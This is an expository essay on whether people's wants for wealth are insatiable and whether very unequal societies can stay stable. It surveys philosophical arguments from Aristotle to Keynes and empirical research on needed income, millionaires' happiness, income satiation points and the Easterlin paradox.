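# Can people ever have enough wealth? Insatiable wants and the stability of very unequal societies

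## The claim that no amount of wealth is enough

Wants are insatiable if people want more wealth however much they already have. Philosophers and economists have argued for more than two thousand years about whether this is true, largely because of its political consequences. If there is a limit to what people want, a society that grows rich enough can hope to satisfy everyone, even if its wealth is very unequally shared. Otherwise, growth makes people more comfortable but leaves them discontented, and anyone who fears that discontent has to change either how people share wealth or what they want.

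### Phaleas, Aristotle and the two obols

According to Aristotle, Phaleas of Chalcedon was the first Greek to propose that all citizens should own equal amounts. He was responding to a common opinion of the time, that every revolution arises from a quarrel over property. He thought a new colony could start with equal holdings, but an established state would have to equalize them slowly through marriage, with the rich only giving dowries and the poor only receiving them.

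Aristotle replied in the second book of the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC. He granted that equal property does a little to stop citizens fighting. But the equal share might be too big or too small, so a lawmaker should aim for a moderate one, and even that will fail if its owners go on wanting more. He thought it more important to equalise desires than possessions, which a state can do only through education. Equal plots would prevent thefts driven by cold or hunger, he argued, but people don't become tyrants to escape the cold. The upper classes would also resent equal property, because they think they deserve more than an equal share of honour.

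Aristotle concluded that desire has no natural limit, and cited a public payment at Athens as evidence. Two obols, a third of a drachma, had once been enough, but people got used to the sum and asked for more. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim took up the idea again in the 1890s.

The example is weaker than it looks. The popular leader Cleophon had introduced the payment, and his rival Callicrates pushed him aside by promising to add a third obol. So the sum rose as politicians competed for support. The Athenians may have grown unhappy with two obols, or they may have been happy with two and taken a third when it was offered.

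Aristotle's own remedy was to teach the better sort of people not to want more, and to stop the rest from getting more, without mistreating them. But he also thought the size of the gap between rich and poor mattered. Gottlieb argues in *Aristotle on Inequality of Wealth* that Aristotle improved on Phaleas, and that his second-best constitution avoids a society with many rich, many poor and few in between.

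### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The best-known argument that wants are limited came from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as those for food and warmth, whatever their neighbours' situation. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above other people. Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected absolute needs to be satisfied, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that people would rather put their further energy into something other than earning.

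Keynes predicted that living standards in the "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a century, which takes growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he thought, humanity would by then have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or come within sight of solving it. People would still need something to do, so he suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected people to come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

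Keynes's forecast depends on how much of what people want is relative, which he never estimated. If a rich household spends most of its money on keeping up with other rich households, eightfold growth brings it no closer to having enough. Some of what it competes for, such as the best address in the city, cannot become more plentiful as incomes rise.

Keynes was right about growth. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts real GDP per person in the United Kingdom in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. But British men's working time fell only by roughly a quarter, from about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011, and a fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, doubts that Keynes meant fifteen hours as the norm for 2030, because Keynes wrote that the urge to work would stay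 strong "for many ages to come". That is a fair reading of the essay, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week comes closer to the truth when free time is counted over a whole lifetime. A British man aged 20 could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Crafts calculates that his expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework together rose by 58 per cent. A fifteen-hour week and the mortality forecasts of Keynes's day would have implied a rise of about 53 per cent. Leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, less than the 56.5 per cent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected, because men now do far more housework. So people did take a good part of their new wealth as free time, but much of it came at the end of life, and the need to save for a long retirement gave them a reason to keep working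 before it.

The economist Kaushik Basu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, blames people's long working hours on greed and the race for relative standing, both of which he thinks Keynes underestimated. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues instead that the well-off seized most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. If so, ordinary people kept working because they never received the abundance, and their long hours are not evidence of how abundance affects wants.

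The distributional story can only be part of the answer. On Crafts's figures, British consumption per person more than doubled between 1931 and 1981, before the period in question, yet men's hours fell by less than a fifth. Hours also kept falling in some countries. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table of OECD data from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), shows that between 1985 and 2024 hours per worker dropped by about 23 per cent in Japan, 10 per cent in France, 6 per cent in Britain and 5 per cent in the United States, and rose slightly in Sweden. (The figures suit comparisons over time within one country, not comparisons of level between countries.) Such different paths among rich countries suggest that working hours depend on law, bargaining and custom as well as on what people want.

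People with five times the income of 1931 still go out to earn more, which counts against Keynes on that point. The record cannot show whether they would do so at fifty times the 1931 income, or how they feel about it.

### Wanting more, staying satisfied, keeping the peace

Arguments about whether people can have enough wealth tend to treat three different claims as one. The first, insatiability, is that people always want more. The second is that more wealth does not leave people lastingly more satisfied. The third is that their dissatisfaction makes an unequal society unstable. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

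Each of three claims can be true without the other two: people always want more wealth, the satisfaction from a higher income fades, and dissatisfaction causes disorder. Imagine a town where one family owns most of the land and everyone else's income has just doubled. In one case, the townspeople keep working overtime for the next raise, but ten years later they still rate their lives well above the old level, and even in lean years they only grumble about the family. Their wants may be insatiable, but their satisfaction has lasted and their discontent is harmless. In a second case, the pleasure wears off within two years, and the townspeople notice this and turn down overtime to go fishing. Satisfaction has faded, but nobody wants more money, and people still only grumble about the family. In a third case, the doubled income pleases them permanently and they want nothing more, but when the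 family cut wages in an earlier year, angry tenants burned down the estate office. Dissatisfaction does cause disorder in that town, but nobody is dissatisfied at the moment.

The claim that no amount of wealth could keep a very unequal society stable depends on satisfaction fading and on discontent turning into trouble. The fact that people want more does little to support the claim, because people who would gladly take more may be content with what they have. Yet most of the familiar evidence, from the third obol to the long working week, is about whether people want more.

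Economics textbooks add to the confusion because they appear to assume that no amount is enough. *Preferences and Utility Functions* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2023), the notes for an introductory course, lists three assumptions about consumers: they can compare any two bundles of goods, their rankings are consistent (someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), and they are never satiated, so more of a good is always better. In the lecture (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2023), the professor explains that the tenth unit need not please anyone as much as the ninth, as long as having it is better than not having it.

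His own example shows the limits of the assumption. Suppose a student's utility, the number that ranks each bundle for her, is the square root of the product of pizza slices and cookies. With two slices, having one, two or three cookies scores 1.41, 2 or 2.45, so each cookie adds less than the one before. But utility in this sense only ranks bundles. Without the square root, the scores become 2, 4 and 6, so each cookie adds the same amount, and the student still makes the same choice between any two bundles. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she enjoys each extra cookie less, let alone whether she is happy.

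Some economists go further and treat choice as a measure of how well a person's life is going, which is a separate and contested step. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the view that people fare better the more their wishes come true from the view that faring well is a state of mind, such as happiness. It also explains that preference is hard to tie closely to both choice and welfare, because people choose partly for the sake of others, or out of duty and tradition. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) rejects equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, even informed and rational ones. If he is right, a person can get everything she prefers and still not be doing well.

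### How researchers measure it

Researchers ask people how content they are because their choices don't show it. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. One British survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and Crafts reports an average answer of 7.8 among 65-year-olds in 2011–15, higher than at any younger age from 20 up. Experienced happiness is how people feel from moment to moment, which researchers measure by asking about yesterday's moods or by prompting people during the day. The parent of a newborn may report high life satisfaction but low experienced happiness.

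Income is the flow of money a person receives in a year, and wealth is the stock of what they own minus what they owe. A retired couple in a paid-off house may have plenty of wealth and little income, while a young surgeon with student debts may have a high income and little wealth.

Studies of money and well-being usually work with the logarithm of income, in an equation of the form

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income),

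where b expresses how strongly the two go together. The logarithm makes equal percentage gains count equally. Going from £20,000 to £40,000 adds b × ln 2, or about 0.69b, and so does going from £200,000 to £400,000, although the second step costs ten times as much. An extra £1,000 adds about 0.049b for the person on £20,000 and 0.005b for the person on £200,000. On a chart in plain pounds such a curve seems to level off, and a reader may take it for a satiation point, the income above which more adds nothing. A logarithmic curve has no such point. It keeps rising, ever more slowly.

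Researchers often express experimental results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers on the 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points, equivalent to one person in five moving up one point. That is small, but it may still be worth having if it costs little to produce and lasts.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In a society of two classes, with equal incomes within each, it is the poorer class's share of the population minus its share of the income. If the poorer half receives a quarter of all income, the Gini is 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. Doubling everyone's income leaves the Gini unchanged but doubles the gap between the classes in pounds. People who care about the ratio between incomes will therefore disagree with people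 who care about the gap in pounds over whether the society has become more unequal.

Writers use "stability" for three conditions that don't always occur together. It can mean that there is no violent unrest, that most people accept the arrangements as legitimate and would keep them if asked, or that the wealth of the rich has stopped pulling away from everyone else's. A police state may have neither unrest nor consent. Aristotle's advice to hold the lower orders down without mistreating them seems to aim mainly at preventing unrest, with consent as a secondary benefit. The wealth gap can also stop widening at a level so extreme that people riot over it. And in an economy where machines did most of the work and few people owned them, voters might peacefully re-elect the same governments for years while the owners' share of wealth climbed.

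## How much money people say they need

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would like. Most named a limit, though a high one.

### The prize an ideal life would take

Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. They then picked one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time, so Bain and Bongiorno took it to mean "as much as possible".

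In 86 per cent of the countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in some a majority chose no more than $1 million. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia, with 32 per cent in the United States. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million and then fell, with very few people choosing $1 billion but many choosing $100 billion. If people simply differed in how much they wanted, the numbers should have kept falling. It looks more as if some people had an amount in mind and a smaller group did not.

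The people in that smaller group tended to be young, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, class, education, political ideology and the country's wealth made no difference. Unlimited wants were more common in countries that put the group before the individual and accept large differences in power, although University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China is such a country and had few of these people. Those who chose the top prize were also more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems. Most would still have spent it on themselves, but for some the unlimited want was to fix something in the world, which no personal fortune could pay for.

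Even if most people want no more than $10 million, a government would struggle to satisfy everyone, because giving that sum to each of a million people would take $10 trillion. Most people's wants may well be finite and still far exceed what any society has been able to provide.

Asking people how much money they need is also a problem because someone on $30,000 a year has never had $10 million, and may think it would be plenty because it is so far away. Economists who study poverty have long suspected something similar. De Vos and Garner (1991), in *An Evaluation of Subjective Poverty Definitions*, describe the reasoning that only people whose income equals the minimum they name have a realistic idea of it, while richer people overestimate it and poorer people underestimate it. If people misjudge the cost of an ideal life in the same way, the lottery winners would soon want a bigger prize.

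The finding about rich and poor countries counts somewhat against this objection, because people in poorer countries should have chosen smaller prizes if the objection were right. But the eight prizes covered a ten-million-fold range, so even if Americans wanted two or three times as much as Ugandans, many people in both countries would still have picked the same lottery.

Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that economists who read the study had a different complaint. They told him he had missed the evidence of Richard Easterlin, an economist known for his work on income and happiness. Easterlin used an American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, including a second car, a vacation home and travel, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that however much people's incomes rose, they still wanted about two more of the goods than they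 had.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same survey. They say that Easterlin had used selected groups of respondents, and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income. With all 11,865 people included, about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. But the list of goods partly produces this result, since someone who owns nine of the ten goods can lack only one, however many other things she wants. The survey's broader questions give better evidence. Only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and that share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s by more than one would expect if the desire for wealth were a fixed trait of human nature.

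Journals have resisted publishing the reanalysis, which Bain attributes to ideology. He also quotes an editor who told him that very few economists literally believe in non-satiation. The dispute is therefore smaller than it sounds, because economists can use the assumption in textbooks to rank pizzas and cookies without believing that it applies to billionaires.

### What millionaires say

The claim that millionaires always want two or three times as much money comes from an interview. Michael Norton of Harvard Business School told *The Atlantic* that "basically everyone", however rich, says they would need two or three times their present wealth to be perfectly happy. HotAir's *The reason many ultrarich people aren’t satisfied with their wealth* (2018) reproduces the remark.

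*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which Norton co-wrote, reports the survey behind the remark. A research firm had surveyed 2,026 people in 17 countries, each worth at least $1 million, for a large financial institution. They rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those who gave less than a 10 were then asked how much more wealth would move them up one point. They could choose no increase, 10 per cent more, 50 per cent more, or twice, five times or ten times as much.

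The most common answer, from 37 per cent, was that no increase would change their happiness. Another 22 per cent said double and 18 per cent said half as much again. The interviewers then asked what it would take to reach a perfect 10, but only of people who thought money could help and who had rated themselves at 8 or below. In this group 27 per cent said ten times their wealth, 25 per cent five times and 23 per cent double. Norton's phrase therefore fits neither question. Nobody could have answered "three times", because it wasn't an option, and "basically everyone" leaves out the largest group. (Some of that group may have meant that they had enough, and others that no realistic sum would cheer them up. Donnelly and colleagues can't tell which.)

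People worth more than $10 million, about 200 of the respondents, named much the same multiples of their wealth as people worth $1 million to $2 million. Someone with $1.5 million who says "double" means $3 million, while someone with $15 million means $30 million. If the first person's wealth grew to $15 million, her target would apparently rise too.

But a millionaire who says she needs double may not have raised her goals as she got richer. Suppose that happiness follows the logarithmic curve from the previous section, and that each doubling of wealth adds one point. Even if her tastes never changed, she would need to double her wealth to gain another point, however rich she was. Rising wants and ordinary diminishing returns would therefore both lead people to name the same multiple at every level of wealth. Her answer is also a forecast of how much happier more money would make her, and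 probably a bad one, as the richest people in the sample were only slightly happier than the rest.

The question was also about what would make the millionaires happier, not what they wanted. A person may think that having ten times their wealth would make them perfectly happy, yet make no effort to get it.

### The income people say they need

Needed income is the income people say they would need to live well or get along. Economists have asked about it for much longer than they have asked about ideal lives, mostly to draw poverty lines. Their estimates of how it changes with what people already have are fairly consistent.

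The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag introduced one version of the question in 1971, asking respondents what household income they would call very low, low, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good in their own circumstances. People with higher incomes give higher amounts. *The Connexion Between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (van Praag, 2004) reports that the amounts are about 5 to 6 per cent higher for every 10 per cent of extra income, an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. At an elasticity of 0, people in the same circumstances would agree on what a good income is, however much they earned. At 1, their standards would rise in full proportion to their income, so no raise would leave them more satisfied in the long run. Van Praag notes that Easterlin and others leaned towards 1, but that he could not find this value in his own data.

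Someone who gets a raise of 10 per cent at first judges her new income by her old standards and is delighted. With an elasticity of 0.6, her idea of a good income then rises by 6 per cent, and she loses more than half of the gain in satisfaction but keeps the rest.

Kapteyn, van de Geer and van de Stadt (1985), in *The Impact of Changes in Income and Family Composition on Subjective Measures*, estimated how quickly the income people say they need adjusts when incomes change. They used interviews with 616 Dutch households in three successive years, which included a question about the income below which the family could not make ends meet. In their model, a person's standard is a weighted average of past incomes, with a weight of 0.67 on her own and 0.33 on other people's. The latest year gets about 64 per cent of the weight, the year before 23 per cent and the year before that 8 per cent,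 so an income has almost no effect after about five years. If her income rises by 10 per cent and stays there, and nobody else's changes, the amount she says she needs rises by about 4 per cent in the first year and eventually by nearly 7 per cent.

Other surveys give lower figures. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, found that Swiss people with 10 per cent more income named a "sufficient" income 4.2 per cent higher. De Vos and Garner estimated that Americans with 10 per cent more income named a minimum income about 4.3 per cent higher, and found a larger increase in the Netherlands. The average Swiss household in Stutzer's data received about 5,650 francs a month and called 4,420 sufficient.

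These numbers mostly compare richer people with poorer people, but the claim about insatiable wants is about what happens to the same person as she gets richer, which can be different. Somebody who underestimates her income will probably underestimate her needs too, which makes income and needs look more closely linked than they are, and people who want a lot may earn more because they want it. Stutzer checked part of this by comparing incomes in 1999 with the minimum that people named in 2000, and got a similar elasticity of 0.45. He also found signs that people raise their standards faster after a gain than they lower them after a loss. If that is right, people whose incomes go up and down would gradually come to need more than their average income would suggest.

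The longest record comes from the American polling company Gallup, which has asked since the 1940s how much a family of four needs to get along in the respondent's community. *Americans Say Families Need $85,000 to Get By* (Evans, 2023) reports that in April 2023 people with household incomes under $40,000 said $66,000 on average, those between $40,000 and $99,999 said $80,000, and those on $100,000 or more said $100,000. The answers were similarly spread out in Gallup's *Americans Say Family of Four Needs Nearly $60K to "Get By"* (2013), from $43,600 to $69,400. If typical incomes in the lowest and highest groups of 2023 were, say, $25,000 and $170,000, then the highest group had almost seven times the income of the lowest but gave an answer only about 50% higher, which is an elasticity of roughly 0.2. This is lower than in the other surveys, which makes sense because respondents were thinking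 about a typical family nearby and not about their own bills.

### Where the chase ends

Suppose that the income people say they need follows the formula

needed income = 100,000^0.4 × income^0.6,

where 0.6 is the elasticity and $100,000 is a figure chosen for illustration. A person on $50,000 says she needs about $66,000. She gets a better job that pays $66,000, and now says $78,000. On $78,000 she says $86,000, and on $86,000 she says $91,000. Every time she reaches her target it has moved, so from the inside it may well feel as if no income would be enough. But the target moves by less each time, and after ten rounds she is asking for less than $500 more. On $100,000 she says she needs $100,000.

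Someone whose income is above that point says he needs less than he has. With $200,000, he says he needs about $152,000. Kapteyn and colleagues describe the process with a thought experiment. If a rich man lost all his income above his stated minimum, he would just about manage, and after a while he would get used to the lower income and name a lower minimum. Repeating this would eventually bring him down to the crossing point, where he says he cannot do with less.

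So wants can grow with every raise and still eventually be met, as long as the elasticity is below 1. How soon depends heavily on how far below 1 it is. Each row of the table starts with a person who has $50,000 and says she needs $66,000.

| Elasticity | What she would say she needs on $100,000 | Income at which she has enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | $89,000 | $81,000 |
| 0.6 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
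| 0.8 | $115,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.9 | $123,000 | $800,000 |
| 0.95 | $128,000 | $12.9 million |
| 1 | $132,000 | never |

Elasticities of 0.9 and 0.95 predict fairly similar answers from people earning $100,000, so a survey of ordinary earners could easily confuse the two. But the incomes at which people would stop wanting more differ enormously. The published estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 are well below the dangerous range, but they come from people with ordinary incomes, and nobody has shown that the same elasticity holds for people with fifty times as much.

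For people never to have enough, the income they say they need would have to stay above their actual income at every level. With an elasticity of exactly 1, this happens if they always need some fixed percentage more than they have, such as the 32 per cent in the last row. (If they always needed 20 per cent less, the elasticity would still be 1, but everyone would have enough.) With an elasticity above 1, anyone whose income passed the crossing point would need more than they had, and the gap would widen as their income grew. Even with an elasticity of 0.6, people could keep needing more if the crossing point kept rising because prices rose, new goods became necessities or other people got richer too.

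The crossing point has moved over the decades. *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time?* (Fisher 1995) collects studies that compare the average answer to Gallup's question with average income across the years. Robert Kilpatrick found that for each 1 per cent rise in real average income, the sum people said they needed to get along rose by about 0.6 per cent. Irving Leveson found 0.65 to 0.67 per cent, Denton Vaughan 0.65 to 0.80, and Lee Rainwater 1. The studies covered different years and measured income differently, but nearly all their estimates are higher than those from comparing individuals in a single American survey, as one would expect if the whole society's standards rise together.

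Some of the rise in what people say they need comes from changes in daily life rather than greater greed. Fisher quotes the economist David Hamilton, who argued in 1962 that the car began as a toy for the sons of the rich and then changed American life so much that ordinary families could not do without one. The lowest budgets that experts drew up in 1908 had no electricity in them, while those of 1960 allowed for lights, a refrigerator and an iron. In constant dollars, bare subsistence in 1960 cost more than a modestly comfortable life had in 1908.

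These budgets also contain the best evidence for the view that people never have enough. Kilpatrick compared three grades of budget with average income between 1905 and 1960. The elasticity with respect to average income was 0.75 for the subsistence budget, 0.88 for the middle one, and almost exactly 1 for "minimum comfort". Most needed-income surveys ask about getting by. If the elasticity rises with the standard of living being asked about, these surveys may understate how fast people's idea of a good life rises, and the elasticity for an ideal life could be close to 1.

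One poll suggests that many people reach an income they consider enough to live comfortably. Gallup's *Americans Have Down-to-Earth Goals for Living Comfortably* (2011) reports that 40 per cent of people with incomes of $100,000 to $149,999 said they could live comfortably on less, compared with 5 per cent of those with $30,000 to $49,999. In the higher group, more people said they needed less than their current income than said they needed more.

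Even if the elasticity is 1 for the whole society, some people can still have enough. Eugene Smolensky, another of the economists Fisher cites, found that comfort budgets in New York stayed at roughly half of national output per person from 1903 to 1959. A household that stays well above such a line is comfortable in every decade, even as the line rises. If a household starts below the line and its income grows only as fast as the average, it can get richer for fifty years and still fall short by the same proportion.

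## Whether more money brings lasting satisfaction

A person can want more money all her life and still be more satisfied each time she gets some. Researchers test whether more money makes people more satisfied by comparing richer and poorer people at one time, and by following people or countries as their incomes change. The first method led to a long dispute over whether there is a satiation point, an income above which more money adds no satisfaction.

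### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known candidate for a sufficient income, $75,000 a year, comes from a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers from 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt worried or sad for much of it.

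Ladder scores rose with income at every level. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher than those with $60,000 to $90,000, and people above $120,000 scored another 0.23 points higher. Mood improved with income at first, but the two richest groups were almost equally likely to have smiled, worried or felt sad. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that mood stops improving somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, and $75,000 is only the midpoint of that range.

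At lower incomes, money seemed to make misfortune less distressing. Among people with less than $1,000 a month, 38 per cent of those without a headache reported worry or sadness, compared with 70 per cent of those with one. Among people with at least $3,000 a month, the figures were 19 and 38 per cent.

A yes-or-no question, though, can't distinguish someone who was cheerful yesterday from someone who was overjoyed, because both answer yes. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, points out that over 80 per cent of the better-off respondents in such surveys already gave the happiest possible answer, so the surveys could not show them getting happier. He instead used a smartphone app that prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to mark how they felt on a sliding scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and collected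 about 1.7 million reports.

Killingsworth found no plateau. Mood rose with the logarithm of income at practically the same rate below $80,000 (0.109 SD per unit of log income) as above it (0.110 SD). At that rate, people with twice the income are about 0.08 SD happier. His participants were employed volunteers, not a random sample, although the spread of their incomes matched the census. Using other methods, researchers found no link between income and daily happiness in the American Time Use Survey, and others replicated that result with a German household panel, according to *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*.

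### The unhappy fifth, and the people above $200,000

Kahneman and Killingsworth then went back to the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy and compared people of the same rank across bands.

Happiness levelled off at higher incomes only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. At the 15th percentile of happiness, each doubling of income up to $100,000 went with about 1.3 more points on a 100-point scale. Beyond $100,000, each doubling went with 0.2 points, which is statistically no different from zero. In the middle of the ranking happiness rose steadily with income, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money can't relieve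 the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression. They compare the Gallup questions, which measured degrees of unhappiness, to a test of mental functioning that most elderly patients pass easily. Such a test can detect dementia but can't rank the healthy.

These differences are all small. The typical person on $250,000 was only about five points out of 100 happier than the typical person on $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much for mood as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

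The reconciliation was flawed because Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the older study, adjusted for inflation, instead of estimating it from the smartphone data. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, notes that their method also let happiness jump at the threshold, and that it jumped upwards among the unhappiest people, which a plateau does not explain. When he fitted the data without a threshold, he could not show that a curve fit better than a straight line. He saw at most a hint of flattening above $200,000, where the data included few people.

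Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also assumed a single break but estimated its location by testing different thresholds and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors. The break lay between $175,000 and $250,000, and above it happiness was flat for happy and unhappy people alike. But the flat part is based on only the top three income brackets, which hold about 9 per cent of the sample, roughly 3,000 people. This method also always finds a best-fitting break, even if the true line has none. Bennedsen calls for more research. Average mood therefore very probably keeps rising up to about $200,000, but the smartphone data can't establish what happens above that.

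### Are the very rich happier?

In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared the life satisfaction of 33,269 Americans with that of two groups of wealthy people from older surveys. One group was 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. The other had 2,129 members, the same number as the first of two surveys of millionaires that Donnelly and colleagues analysed. Average satisfaction on a 7-point scale was just above 4 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*. The gap in satisfaction between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people.

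Satisfaction hardly rises with wealth among the millionaires, although it should rise noticeably if wealth itself explained these gaps. Donnelly and colleagues report that average satisfaction in the first survey was between 5.79 and 5.97 for every wealth group, from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. More than a third of these millionaires had a personal income below $50,000, yet they were no less satisfied than those who earned more, and those who earned over $1 million were slightly less satisfied. People in the smartphone sample with incomes under $50,000 were far less satisfied than millionaires in the same income range.

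Owning a fortune may matter much more than earning one, or the groups may differ in other ways. The millionaires were mostly married, middle-aged men from 17 countries who took part in a commercial survey, while the smartphone users were working Americans of all ages. The comparison shows that rich people are more satisfied than ordinary earners, but not that satisfaction rises steadily between the two groups.

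Millionaires were measurably happier than the least wealthy millionaires only if they had more than $8 million in the first survey, or more than $10 million in the second, and the difference was 0.1 to 0.2 SD. The source of the money mattered about as much. Millionaires who reported getting their wealth more from inheritance or marriage were slightly less happy than those who had made it through work, business or investment. Perhaps people value money more when they have worked for it, but those who make a fortune may also be healthier, cleverer or more driven than those who inherit one.

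Comparing people's income and happiness at a single moment leaves it unclear which causes the other. Happier people are more likely to finish college and win promotion, so part of the link exists because happiness leads to higher income. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 per cent of the link between income and mood. This could be because money gives people control or because people who feel in control earn more.

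A high income also usually comes with a demanding job. In Killingsworth's more recent data, happiness rose with income only outside working hours, and most people were less happy at work the more they earned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work*. Comparing happiness across incomes therefore mixes the effect of money with the effect of the work that earned it.

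### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 Richard Easterlin pointed out a conflict that economists still disagree about. At any given time, richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, and people in richer countries report being happier than people in poorer ones. Yet average happiness in the United States had not risen as Americans got richer.

Bartolini and Sarracino (2014), in *It's not the economy, stupid!*, describe the two usual explanations. On the hedonic treadmill, people compare their income with their own past income, so a gain stops feeling like a gain once they are used to it. On the positional treadmill, they compare it with other people's, so a rise that everybody gets leaves nobody ahead.

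The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 that the paradox does not exist. Using data from many more countries, they found that well-being rises with national income, and a 2010 paper with a third co-author confirmed this. Easterlin and his colleagues answered that Stevenson and Wolfers had mixed long series with short ones. Income and happiness rise and fall together over a few years of recession and recovery, but Easterlin argued that the link disappears over the long run.

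Bartolini and Sarracino also found that changes in national income were correlated with changes in well-being over two years, less so over about six, and not at all over periods of at least 15 years. Their long-run sample covered 27 countries, none of them formerly communist. Trends in the share of people who belonged to a club or association predicted long-run well-being much better than economic growth did.

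The missing long-run link between growth and satisfaction is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a real link would be hard to detect. In the Swedish data described below, life satisfaction rises by 0.35 to 0.5 SD for each unit of log income. If the same held for whole countries, a country that grew one percentage point a year faster than another for 15 years would gain 0.15 more in log income and roughly 0.1 points more in average satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale. A strike, a scandal or a small change in the questionnaire could hide a difference that small. With 27 countries, a clear pattern would be surprising whether or not the link exists.

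### How a reference level catches up

Hedonic adaptation, the fading of a gain or loss in well-being after circumstances change, is easy to write as a formula. Suppose that

satisfaction = 5 + 0.1 × (income − reference income),

with both incomes in thousands of dollars. The reference income is what the person has got used to. Each year it closes half of the gap to the previous year's income:

new reference = old reference + 0.5 × (last year's income − old reference).

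A woman has earned $40,000 for years, so her reference is also $40,000 and her satisfaction is 5. Then her income rises to $50,000 and stays there. In the first year she is $10,000 above her reference, and her satisfaction rises to 6. In the second year her reference rises to $45,000, so the gap shrinks to $5,000 and her satisfaction falls to 5.5. After that the gap halves every year. The right-hand column of the table shows a milder version, in which her reference stops rising at $46,000, after covering 60 per cent of the raise.

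| Year | Income | Satisfaction, full adaptation | Satisfaction, 60 per cent adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raise | $40,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | $50,000 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | $50,000 | 5.50 | 5.70 |
| 3 | $50,000 | 5.25 | 5.55 |
| 4 | $50,000 | 5.13 | 5.48 |
| 5 | $50,000 | 5.06 | 5.44 |
| Long run | $50,000 | 5.00 | 5.40 |

The two columns look similar for the first year or two, so a study has to follow people for several years to tell them apart.

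Suppose she gets a raise of $2,000 every year and adapts fully. Her reference closes half of the gap between it and her income each year, so the gap settles at $4,000, where her reference also rises by $2,000 a year. Her satisfaction stays at 5.4 for as long as the raises continue. If the raises doubled to $4,000 a year, she would settle at 5.8, and if they stopped, she would sink back to 5. Under full adaptation, satisfaction depends on how fast income grows and not on how high it is. A country of such people would feel better in a boom and worse in a slump, with no upward trend over the decades, which is what Easterlin says the data show.

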